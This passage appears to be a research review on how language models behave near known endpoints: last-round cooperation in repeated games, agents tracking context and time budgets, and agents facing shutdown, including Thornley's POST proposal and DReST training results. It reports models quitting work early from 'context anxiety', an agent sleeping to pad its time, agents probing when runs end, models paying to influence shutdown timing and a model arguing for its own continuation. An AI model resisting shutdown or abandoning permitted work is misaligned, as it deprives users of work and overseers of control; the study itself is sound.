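| 1 | 10.3% | 9.2% | 16.2% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 27.4% | 21.4% | 38.4% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 37.6% | 24.0% | 37.8% |

In games that lasted four rounds on average, people cooperated in 37.6% of choices when the end was random and 21.4% when it was fixed. Because the average length was the same, this difference comes from what the players knew about the end. Theory predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, since selfish, fully rational players would never cooperate in games with a fixed end.

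### Language models with random ends

The models' averages look similar to the human ones, except in the first row. A random end with one expected round means the chance of continuing is zero, so both versions are the same one-round game. People treated them almost alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned a chance of continuing.

Two of the six models account for nearly all of this difference. Claude 3.5 cooperated in 37.5% of choices with a fixed end and 100% with a random end, and Claude 3.7 in 25% and 62.5%. The other four averaged about 9% in both. With four expected rounds, those four cooperated slightly less with a random end (14%) than with a fixed one (18%), the opposite of the human result. The one-round percentages are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each model made only 32 choices, so the differences between models are probably based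 on little data.

The payoffs in this experiment were 100, 65, 35 and 10 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against grim trigger, a player who defects gains 35 points now and loses 30 in each later round, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the chance of continuing is at least about 0.54. The models' cooperation rate hardly changed when that chance rose from 0.5 to 0.75, even though this crosses the threshold. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models respond to whether there may be later rounds but not to how likely those rounds are.

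In a different experiment, one model did respond to the probability that the match would end. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) entered models in tournaments against ten fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The prompt gave the chance that the match would end after each round and told the model to maximise its total score. The table compares two models' cooperation rates with a player's expected score against grim trigger.

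| Chance of stopping | Points for cooperating | Points for defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

The probability of continuing is well above 1/2 for the first two chances of stopping and well below it for the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its behaviour accordingly, whereas GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had the least to gain from doing so. One of GPT-4o mini's written explanations mentions the 75% chance that the match would end, but gives building trust as the reason to cooperate anyway. A model's explanation can therefore include the relevant probability even when its choice does not follow from it.

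Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. After each of the five phases, strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase, so the mix of opponents changed. In the tournament with a 75% chance of stopping, GPT-4o mini disappeared after two phases, having made 194 choices. By the end, Gemini held 16 of the 24 places and was mostly playing against defectors. But three quarters of the matches had only one round, so Gemini's defections can't mostly be reactions to its partner's earlier moves in the match.

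The tournaments also stopped every match after 30 rounds. With a 10% chance of stopping after each round, about 5% of matches would reach this limit. The listed contents of the prompt don't include the limit, so the models had no particular round to treat as the last.

### The tenth round

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers and told them the total number of rounds and the current round number. The table shows how often five of them cooperated in ten-round games.

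| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of games in each of the first nine rounds, but never in the tenth. Affonso compares this with the model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a player builds a good reputation and exploits it at the end, but looking one step ahead is enough to explain the drop. Against tit-for-tat, a player earns 32 points by defecting only in round 10, 30 by also defecting in round 9, and 14 by defecting throughout. Gemini 3 Pro took the first step of the unravelling argument, and any further step would have lowered its score against such an opponent.

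GPT-5 Nano defected almost from the start. A player would do this if it reasoned backward from the last round to the first, or if it treated each round as a separate game. The cooperation rates are consistent with both explanations.

Claude Opus 4.6 showed no last-round effect, cooperating in 40 of 72 games in round 9 and 41 of 72 in round 10. These games include several versions of the prisoner's dilemma, public-goods games and a commons dilemma. In the commons dilemma, players share a resource that collapses if they take too much, and the selfish solution is to stay just below that point. Selfish play would therefore not clearly mean zero cooperation in the last round of every game counted here.

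### Valuing cooperation or overlooking the end

Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 and some related models value cooperation for its own sake. Fairness and mutual benefit appear in their written reasoning even in the last round. Across all rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 used words for fairness 4.7 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.2 times for GPT-5 Nano. But written reasons don't show what caused a choice, and Affonso accepts that these models may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction.

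That alternative can't quite be right as it stands, because defecting in the last round takes no backward induction. The model only has to use the fact that no round follows. It might fail to do so if it habitually returns cooperation in every round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. If 59% of its opponents cooperated in round 9, these two rates alone would give about 57% cooperation in round 10.

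This is hard to check because Claude Opus 4.6 and the other frontier models played only against fixed strategies, some of which defect often or always. The 56.9% therefore reflects the mix of opponents as well as the model, and it isn't comparable with the 10% to 20% for people, who mostly played against other people.

A player that cooperates in the last round simply to give its partner points would do so even if the partner had defected. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated after a defection, so if it has a value that favours cooperating in the last round, that value is closer to fairness or reciprocity than to generosity. The evidence is indirect because the conditional cooperation rates combine all rounds, and a selfish player may also have reasons to reciprocate in earlier rounds.

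Some results count against the idea that models of this family simply overlook the last round. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closely related model, cooperated about half as often in round 10 as in round 9, so it did react to the last round. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the older Claude models sometimes cooperated in a fixed one-round game, where they had no previous move to copy and no later round to consider. But their cooperation rose sharply when only the wording changed, so it doesn't seem to come from a stable value either.

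The models may also not have been trying to maximise their own points, and cooperating in the last round is a mistake only for a player with that goal. The sample prompt in Affonso's paper gives the payoffs but doesn't include an instruction to maximise them. Affonso planned versions with different stated goals but did not run them at scale.

In a more direct test, researchers would ask the model which move earns the most points in round 10, then have it play that round against a partner who has cooperated throughout, with the reward for defecting set at 5, 7 or 50. If the model names defection but cooperates anyway, misunderstanding the game doesn't explain its cooperation. If it starts defecting as the reward rises, it is trading off cooperation against points rather than following a fixed habit. The difference matters for oversight because a habit of cooperating might disappear when a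 model reasons more carefully about the last round.

Either explanation may hold for only one version of a model. Affonso found that, across all cooperation games, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

### What a last-round test has to disclose

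A test of last-round behaviour is informative only if the players know which round is the last. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) found in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* that their own earlier experiment did not meet this condition. Seven models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and could exchange messages before each choice. The first paper described games of random length, between 7 and 15 rounds, with a maximum that the players knew. In fact, every game lasted 15 rounds, and the prompt showed only the current round number.

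The first paper treated cooperation as a departure from backward induction, which predicts no cooperation. The correction withdraws this comparison because the models had not been told when the games would end, so they could not reason backward from the last round. When the end is unknown, cooperation can be rational for a player who thinks more rounds are likely. Steady cooperation up to round 15 in these games therefore doesn't show that a model would cooperate in a round it knew to be the last.

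The records also contained a false end-of-game effect. The models could write at most 1,024 tokens per answer, and some used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The software recorded each empty answer as a defection. This happened in 78% of Kimi K2's choices, and the first paper had credited that model with strategically timing its defections. Pechon-Elkins and Chun retracted the claim and recalculated the cooperation rates without the empty answers.

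| Rounds | Answers that were not empty | Cooperation in those answers | Cooperation as first recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 94.9% | 94.5% | 89.7% |
| 5–6 | 87.4% | 93.8% | 82.0% |
| 9–10 | 85.1% | 89.4% | 76.1% |
| 11–15 | 84.9% | 89.5% | 76.0% |

The recorded cooperation rate fell by about 14 percentage points, but the rate among non-empty answers fell by only 5. Most of the recorded decline came from empty answers, which became more common as the game went on. In a game with a known end, the same error could easily be mistaken for unravelling.

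Researchers who test cooperation in games with a known last round should publish the exact prompt, including any information about the total length, the current round and any maximum. They should also say whether each player knows that the partner has the same information. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a player who defects in round 9 is guarding against a partner who has misjudged when the game ends.

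The results should give each round's cooperation rate without missing answers, with separate rates for after the partner cooperated and after the partner defected. Otherwise, a low rate in round 10 could mean that the model exploited cooperative partners, or only that it was playing against partners who had already defected.

A control group would help isolate the effect of knowing when the game ends. For example, researchers could tell one group of models at the start that the game has ten rounds, while another group plays the same opponents with a 10% chance of stopping after every round. Comparing the two groups' choices in round 10, among games in which the partner has always cooperated, would show how much the known end changes the model's choice. The researchers would have to run many more games with the random end, since only about 39% of them would reach round 10.

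## Language-model agents that track their own limits

Affonso's prompts gave every model the number of rounds in its game. A language-model agent that writes software or searches the web for hours often has no such number. It may also face several limits at once, some of which interrupt the work without ending it.

### What an agent can run out of

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines a model's context as the text it works from, and its context window as the maximum number of tokens this text can contain. A program called a harness carries out the model's tool calls, such as web searches, and enforces any other limits the designer sets on tokens, tool calls or time.

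| Limit | What the agent can observe | What it has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The text in its context | How many tokens that text takes up, unless the harness reports it |
| Token budget | The output that is still in its context | Tokens spent so far, and tokens still needed |
| Tool-call budget | Each call and its result | How many more calls the task needs |
| Deadline in seconds | Timestamps, or a clock it can call | The time since the last reading |

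Some harnesses tell the model how much of its context window remains. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes an Anthropic feature that does this after each tool call. Time is harder to track because, as *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out, a model observes tokens, not elapsed time. According to *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), a model that knew its own writing speed could in theory estimate elapsed time from how much it has written. But it can't measure the time it spends waiting for a user this way, because it writes nothing while it waits.

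When an agent's context window fills up, the harness can replace older text with a summary, which developers call compaction, and let the agent continue. With compaction available, an agent that rushes to finish because its window is nearly full makes the same mistake as a robot that treats a training cut-off as the real end of its task.

### Finishing early to save space

In September 2025, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first model it had seen that was aware of its own context window. When the model judged that the window was nearly full, it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety", a term that describes the behaviour, whether or not the model feels anything.

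The model's estimates of its remaining space were very precise but consistently too low. Instructions at the start of the prompt didn't stop it from finishing early, so Cognition repeated them at the end. The company also enabled a version of the model with a window of one million tokens but capped usage at 200,000, and the model then behaved normally.

This is a developer's observation, and Cognition did not publish a controlled test. In its post, Cognition did not report how often the model stopped early with either window, or whether the million-token version differed in other ways.

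In a 2026 post about long-running coding agents, Anthropic describes the same behaviour and a different remedy. Compaction alone was not enough for Sonnet 4.5 because, according to Anthropic, it doesn't give the agent a clean slate. Anthropic instead cleared the context completely and started a fresh agent with a structured handover that described the state of the work and the next steps. This worked, but a reset takes extra tokens and time, and it works only if the handover contains everything the next agent needs.

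With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic no longer needed the resets. The first post says the model "largely removed" the behaviour, while Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says it was gone. Neither post gives a rate, so some early stopping may have remained.

Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, still tended to finish early after a warning. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four models a live display of context use, a warning near the limit, and a command to replace old history with a summary. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Opus mostly responded to its first warning by returning an answer, while the other three mostly summarised and continued. The warning was accurate, so finishing was not necessarily a mistake. But across all limits Opus used the summary command in only 4% of tasks, and with tight limits it scored lower than when the harness summarised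 for it.

### Giving up on the Tower of Hanoi

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) looked for context anxiety in a controlled setting by giving six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, but all the problems fitted within the models' token limits. A panel of language models then read the six models' written reasoning and flagged statements that the task was too long to complete.

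| Model | Share of failures in which the model gave up, citing its limits |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model that prompted the term, rarely failed this way. The puzzle may therefore measure something different from what Cognition saw in long coding sessions, where the context fills up gradually and the model sometimes finishes without giving a reason.

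Attempts with these statements were 15 percentage points less accurate than others by the same model with the same number of disks. When they succeeded, their answers were 54% longer. These are correlations, and part of the drop in accuracy arises because a model that gives up fails by definition. Models that expressed such worries also overestimated the tokens a solution took by about 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. But they gave these estimates after their attempts, so this doesn't show that a wrong estimate made them stop.

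Training can change the behaviour. Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on correct solutions to puzzles with even numbers of disks, none of which contained such statements, and tested it on odd numbers. With seven disks, the rate of detected anxiety fell from 0.63 to 0.34, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or one more problem out of 30. The model had become more likely to attempt the long puzzles but hardly better at solving them.

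### Training, imitation or long inputs

One possible cause is truncation in training. If a model gets no reward when it hits a token limit before answering, it gets more reward for a rough early answer than for running over, so it learns to hurry when the limit seems close. Length penalties could have a similar effect. Devoto and colleagues note that the developers of Kimi K3 penalised overly long runs, which may have taught the model to save tokens even when it had space, though they didn't test this explanation.

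Models may also be imitating hurried people. Their training text includes many examples of people skipping steps and wrapping up when time is short, and a message that the context window is nearly full might prompt the same style. Imitation would be hard to distinguish from the effects of truncation without training two copies of a model, one with a token limit and one without.

The agent might also finish early because it gets worse on long inputs. *Context Compaction Theory* describes "context rot", a decline in reasoning quality as the context grows, which often begins well before the window is full. Cognition's trick is some evidence against this as the main cause, because the early finishing stopped after Cognition changed the size of the window, even though it still allowed up to 200,000 tokens of text. Anthropic also treats loss of coherence on long tasks as a separate problem. A proper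 test would keep the text the same and vary only the displayed limit, as in the two-clock test.

### Whether an accurate display helps

Accurately showing an agent its remaining budget can improve results, but the size of the benefit varies widely. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents a budget of 100 calls to a search tool and 100 to a tool for opening pages. After every tool response, their Budget Tracker showed the agent how many calls it had used and how many remained. The tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three test sets.

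On one test set, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.8% with the tracker and a budget of 10, compared with 12.6% without the tracker and a budget of 100. Without the tracker, the agent left most of the larger budget unused, making about 14 searches and opening between one and two pages per question before it stopped because it thought it had an answer or was stuck. But the tracker also came with advice on how to search at different budget levels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the budget numbers.

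The effect was larger in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, where two copies of a model negotiated a job contract within four to six minutes. A simulated speaking speed converted their words into seconds. GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when it was told only the total time at the start, and in 32% when it was shown the remaining seconds at every turn. The offers were almost equally good in both versions, but the agents accepted them more often when they could see the remaining time.

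The same model closed at least 98% of deals when the limit was a number of turns, so it could negotiate under a limit it could count. In a follow-up experiment, agents were told to work out the remaining time themselves. The table shows how often they reached a deal.

| What the agents were told | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total time, once | 43.3% | 1.7% | 16.3% |
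| To track the time themselves | 55.7% | 35.7% | 14.3% |
| The remaining time, at every turn | 70.3% | 23.7% | 35.3% |

Tracking the time helped one model more than the display did and slightly hurt another. In the main experiment, the display significantly improved results for only five of the ten model configurations, partly because some of the others rarely reached a deal in any condition.

Knowing how much budget is left also helps an agent little if it can't judge how much it needs. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models in four environments, including a box-pushing puzzle and software repair. They then replayed each run up to every intermediate step, told the model what it had spent so far, and asked it either to estimate a range for how much more it would spend or to say that the task was impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and environment,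 the models underestimated the remaining spending more often than they overestimated it.

The models also recognised failure late. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after spending 60% of the budget. Stopping a run once the model rated the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This optimism is the opposite of context anxiety, so agents don't have a general tendency to stop too soon.

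Training improved these judgements unevenly. After fine-tuning, a small model's accuracy at predicting whether a task was feasible rose from 25.5% to about 90%. But even with reinforcement learning added, its predicted cost ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time. The language model that Li, Cao and colleagues trained with token budgets, described earlier, learned the different skill of fitting its answer to a requested length.

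Agents can exceed a budget even when they see what they are spending. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agents completed more tasks when they saw the cost of their tool calls, but GPT-4.1 mini still overspent in 32.8% of tasks. If overspending does real harm, the harness has to block it.

### Working for a requested time

A user may want an agent to keep working for an hour, not just to finish within one. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *AgentTime* on 222 tasks, with requested working times from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent worked on every task three times, and the requested time usually quadrupled from one attempt to the next. All the agents could check a clock, and nothing forced them to stop at the requested time.

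| Agent | Within 5% of the request | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the request. On a subset of tasks, swapping the harnesses of Fable and Astra changed this behaviour much less than swapping the models did, so most of the difference comes from the models.

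Agents that finished on time didn't always work until the end. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 49 on-time Astra runs on tasks that involved using tools. In 11, the agent was still making progress near the end. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. The agents that slept let time pass without using it, like the stalling agents described earlier, but here the user had asked for the full period. Extra work might not have helped much, since the longest requested time gave a better score than the shortest on only about a quarter of tasks.

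The agents relied heavily on time cues in their records. When asked afterwards how long a run had taken, Sol was typically wrong by a factor of 1.07 with its full record and 5.38 after the researchers removed timestamps and other cues. Before starting a task, all three agents overestimated their running time more often than not, whereas the models in Lin and colleagues' study underestimated their remaining costs. An agent's errors about one limit therefore don't predict its errors about another.

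An agent that can see the time may still not use it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tests whether agents consider how much time has passed when they decide whether to call a tool. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko report that agents in that study kept making mistakes even with timestamps.

### Showing a false limit

Cognition gave the model a real million-token window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens without telling the model. The model therefore behaved as if it had more room than it would get, and Cognition reports that it stopped taking shortcuts.

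A misleading signal can also make an agent hurry. In one version of the negotiation experiment, a message on every turn, even the first, told the agent that the deadline was approaching and to act with urgency. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed more deals with this message than with the accurate countdown. The message gave no information about the time left, so it seems to have helped by telling the model to hurry. But an agent that always hurries can't tell when to hold out for a better offer.

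Overstating the limit leaves the agent unprepared for the real one. Cognition saw Sonnet 4.5 write more notes near the end of its context window, so with a stated limit of a million tokens, it would probably write fewer before a real cap of 200,000. This mattered less for Devin, which had its own system for summarising and storing information that worked better than the model's notes. Without such a system, an agent could lose work at the cap.

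The agent may also discover that its stated limit is false. If the harness summarises its history at 200,000 tokens, the agent can see that the million-token figure wasn't its real limit. A false deadline is even easier to detect, because many agents can call a clock and find timestamps in their files. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation of agents that used an external signal to probe when their runs would end. Those agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs.

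An agent that has detected one false display of its limit has reason to rely less on the next. Suppose that an agent loses 1 point by finishing early and 10 by hitting the limit unprepared. When the display shows plenty of room, the agent should continue only if the chance that the display is wrong is below 10%. If designers overstate the limit more often than that, and the agent's estimate reflects this, it should finish early even when the display is accurate, which is the behaviour the false displays were meant to prevent. Nobody appears to have measured how quickly real models start to rely less on such displays, or whether they also rely less on other messages from the developer.

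Designers can often get the same benefit by telling the agent what will happen at the limit. If the harness will summarise the history and let the work continue, the designer can truthfully tell the agent that it has no reason to rush. Devoto and colleagues showed that a plain instruction can change an agent's timing. With a limit of 128,000 tokens and no advice on timing, Kimi K3 typically first summarised its history when the context was 29% full. When the prompt told it to consider summarising only from 85%, it waited until about 84%. The instruction didn't make every model manage its context well, since Opus 5.5 almost never summarised when given it.

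## Agents that expect to be shut down

Sometimes a limit permanently ends an agent's work because an operator plans to shut the agent down or replace it with another model. An agent that expects this might behave worse in its last steps or try to prevent the shutdown.

### The final-period argument

The first possibility rests on the same reasoning that predicts defection in a known last round. For an AI agent, the argument has three premises:

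1. The agent knows when it will stop.
2. Its good behaviour depends partly on later reward or correction.
3. After the last step, neither can reach it.

If all three hold, the agent loses that reason to behave well at the end. It may have other reasons to behave well, and it may have nothing to gain from behaving badly, so it won't necessarily do harm.

The first premise is often false, since a coding agent usually can't tell when its user will close the session. It becomes true when somebody tells the agent about a coming shutdown or the agent reads about it in its files.

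The second premise, that good behaviour depends on future reward, is doubtful for language models. Rewards change a model's weights during training, but no reward follows an answer in ordinary use, so the model's good behaviour there can't depend on a reward still to come. It comes from dispositions learned in training, and a disposition to be honest need not lapse at the last step.

But a trained disposition can depend on the time. The time-aware Hopper dives at step 299 because training reinforced diving there, and it doesn't have to work out that later rewards won't count. If training episodes end at a recognisable point and bad consequences after it never count, an agent can learn to neglect them without any calculation. The reply about dispositions therefore works only if training also rewarded good behaviour in the last steps.

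Training can also shape how a model responds to being shut down. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model that was fine-tuned on single answers treating its continued operation as worth preserving, then tested in conversations of up to eight turns about shutdown, replacement and similar events. In one conversation, the model played a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. It argued clearly for its own continued use, but did not refuse to cooperate or deceive anybody.

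The third premise depends on what the agent values. Nobody can correct an agent after it shuts down, but an agent that cares about what happens after that still has a reason to avoid making it worse.

### Three kinds of agent

An agent whose goals cover only the time before shutdown neglects what happens afterwards, like the agent that ran its machine hot in the last five steps. It gains from delaying shutdown only if shutdown can be postponed and the extra steps would bring more reward. If Vₖ is the most reward it can get with k steps left, a delay of m steps is worth Vₖ₊ₘ − Vₖ.

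Suppose the delivery robot is empty-handed at the customer's door with one step left. V₁, V₂ and V₃ are all zero, so one or two extra steps are worth nothing. V₄ is 3, so the robot would give up as much as 3 points for three extra steps. Extra steps can also have a negative value. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that shuts itself down as soon as it can, because its rewards are negative until shutdown and zero afterwards.

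An agent whose goals extend past its shutdown has a reason to act beforehand to influence what happens afterward, even if the shutdown date is fixed. Suppose an agent plants 10 trees a day and will be shut down in five days, but it values every tree planted in the next 100 days, whoever plants it.

| What happens | Trees planted in 100 days |
|---|---|
| The agent plants for 5 days and nobody continues | 50 |
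| It spends one of the 5 days training volunteers, who then plant 3 a day | 325 |
| It spends one day preventing the shutdown and plants on the other 99 | 990 |
| It stops after 5 days and a successor plants 12 a day | 1,190 |

The same goal can lead the agent to train volunteers, resist shutdown or welcome it, depending on what the agent can do and who will continue the work.

The third kind of agent is indifferent to when it stops. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives the example of an agent that values only paperclips. By resisting shutdown, the agent gives up one paperclip but makes a later stop more likely. The table shows the total number of paperclips, with the probability of each stopping time in brackets.

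| When the agent stops | Allows shutdown | Resists shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| After one step | 1 (0.9) | 0 (0.1) |
| After two steps | 3 (0.1) | 2 (0.9) |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average resists shutdown. The indifferent agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each stopping time. Resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip in both rows, so it allows the shutdown.

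This indifference applies only to the stopping time. If the agent's goals also end when it stops, it will still run the machine hot as a known stopping time approaches.

Researchers often cite theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021 to argue that most goals lead agents to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that how an agent would act under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about how it will act with the values it has. For example, the tree planter's choice depends on its successor.

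### Preferences only between equal lengths

Thornley proposes building agents of the third kind. They should satisfy a condition Thornley calls "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one run, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Under POST, an agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths.

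He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. Under POST, an agent might choose at random between a short run with one paperclip and a long run with three. It would still choose at random if the long run offered 300. No single scale of value can describe such an agent, because it prefers 300 paperclips to three when the runs are equally long.

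Thornley argues that POST does not make an agent resist shutdown about half the time, as it may first seem to, because a capable agent outside training is never certain when it will stop. Resisting and allowing shutdown both leave some chance of every stopping time, so the agent is choosing between two sets of probabilities over the same trajectory lengths, and POST allows it to prefer one.

Thornley then assumes that a competent agent won't use up resources to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them. Someone with no favourite ice cream, for example, wouldn't bribe the seller to bias a wheel that picks the flavour. From this assumption and POST, extended to uncertain outcomes, he proves that the agent never uses up resources to change the probabilities of different stopping times, a property he calls Neutrality. Resisting shutdown almost always takes time,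 energy or computing power, so the agent doesn't resist.

With some further assumptions, the agent behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect its stopping time, even though its beliefs can be accurate. It can still make long-term investments, such as giving up $1 now for $3 later. Thornley expects POST to be easier to train than an aversion to resisting shutdown, because a trainer can observe the length of a run, whereas what counts as resistance depends on complicated human judgements.

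### A reward for varying the length

To train such an agent, researchers place it in the same environment several times and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices. The reward function, called DReST, penalises it for choosing the same length repeatedly. In round i, the reward is

λ^(n − (i−1)/L) × c/m

Here c is the agent's score, m is the best possible score for the length it chose, L is the number of available lengths, and n is how often it chose this length in earlier rounds. The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

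Dividing by m removes the advantage of long runs that offer a higher score. The first factor rewards the agent for varying the length of its runs. With two lengths, λ = 0.9 and 32 rounds, this factor averages about 0.50 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1.02 if it chooses by a coin toss. Strict alternation would do slightly better, but an agent without memory can't alternate, so its best policy is to randomise, as in Singh and colleagues' example of two states that look identical.

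*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* tested DReST on simple agents in small grids. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied it to neural networks. Their agents collected coins in grids with a button that delays shutdown. In grids they had not trained on, agents with an ordinary reward chose the same episode length almost every time. DReST agents scored 0.75 to 0.77 on a scale where 1 means an even split between lengths. They also collected 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices helped prevent overfitting to the training grids.

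They also fine-tuned language models, but later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of their first results. An October 2026 update to *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports new experiments with larger models and the options in random order. In training, each model chose when it would be shut down and how well to do a task.

The main test let the models influence the timing of the shutdown in exchange for lower scores. In one question, a summary of a legal case would score 3 after an early shutdown and 9 after a late one, and the chance of a late shutdown was 35%. The model could raise that chance to 75%, but its summary would then score 1 after an early shutdown and 7 after a late one. This would raise the average score from 5.1 to 5.5, but an agent that satisfies Neutrality would decline because the score is 2 lower for each shutdown time.

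The table shows how often the models paid to influence the shutdown. In the second test, the average gain from doing so was small.

| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary reward | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
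| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST reduced the rate for every model, but on the main test all four still paid in about two thirds of their answers or more. Some of the reduction could come from more random answers, which would pull every rate towards 50%. Randomness alone can't explain the rates below 50% for Qwen and Granite, although Granite's is only just below. If their choices had simply become random, DReST models would also have paid for an earlier shutdown, but they almost never did. The questions were hypothetical and close in format to the training data, so it is unclear how the models would act if they could really influence their shutdown.

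In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong instead looked for learning rules that interruptions don't distort. Suppose an operator often stops the delivery robot halfway down the corridor. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best next action, whatever the operator makes the robot do, so the robot need not learn from the interruptions that the corridor is a bad route. The related algorithm Sarsa uses the action taken next, so it needs a modification. Such learning rules keep an agent from learning to avoid interruptions, but they don't give an agent that already values running longer a reason to accept a permanent shutdown.

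### What indifference gives up

An agent that ignores its influence on the stopping time can be reckless. In Thornley's example, an agent earns money for its user. Honest work earns $1 now and leaves a 99% chance of staying in operation to earn another $100. Stealing earns $2 now but leaves only a 1% chance of earning the $100. Honest work earns about $100 on average and stealing about $3, but the agent steals because it ignores the effect on its chance of staying in operation and stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down early.

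Thornley replies that operators can then shut the agent down and retrain it to count theft as a cost. They can repeat this as often as necessary because the agent doesn't resist. This is a good answer for mistakes that people can repair, but retraining doesn't undo serious harm from the first attempt.

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the method lowers performance too much. In the grids, a DReST agent keeps choosing at random between a short run and a long one, however many more coins the long run offers. The usefulness score doesn't measure this loss, because it compares the agent only with the best run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Outside training, such an agent might fail to ask for more time whenever asking had a small downside, even if its user would gain a lot.

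Thorstad also doubts that the problem is severe enough to justify this loss. People tend to ask an agent to shut down when something is going wrong, so the request gives the agent information. An agent that cares about human preferences may then conclude that stopping serves its goals better. Thornley's proposal is meant for agents that don't care about human preferences, so the disagreement is largely about how likely developers are to produce such agents by accident.

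Indifference also does not rule out all resistance to shutdown. Before a coin toss, an agent might build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf only if the toss goes well. In Thornley's example, the agent builds the robot because doing so raises average earnings in runs with the later stopping time from $2.50 to $3.33. Thornley expects such arrangements to be rare because of their cost. An agent might also create helpers that resist shutdown. Exact copies of the agent would share its indifference, but other helpers might not.

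### Tests that announce a shutdown

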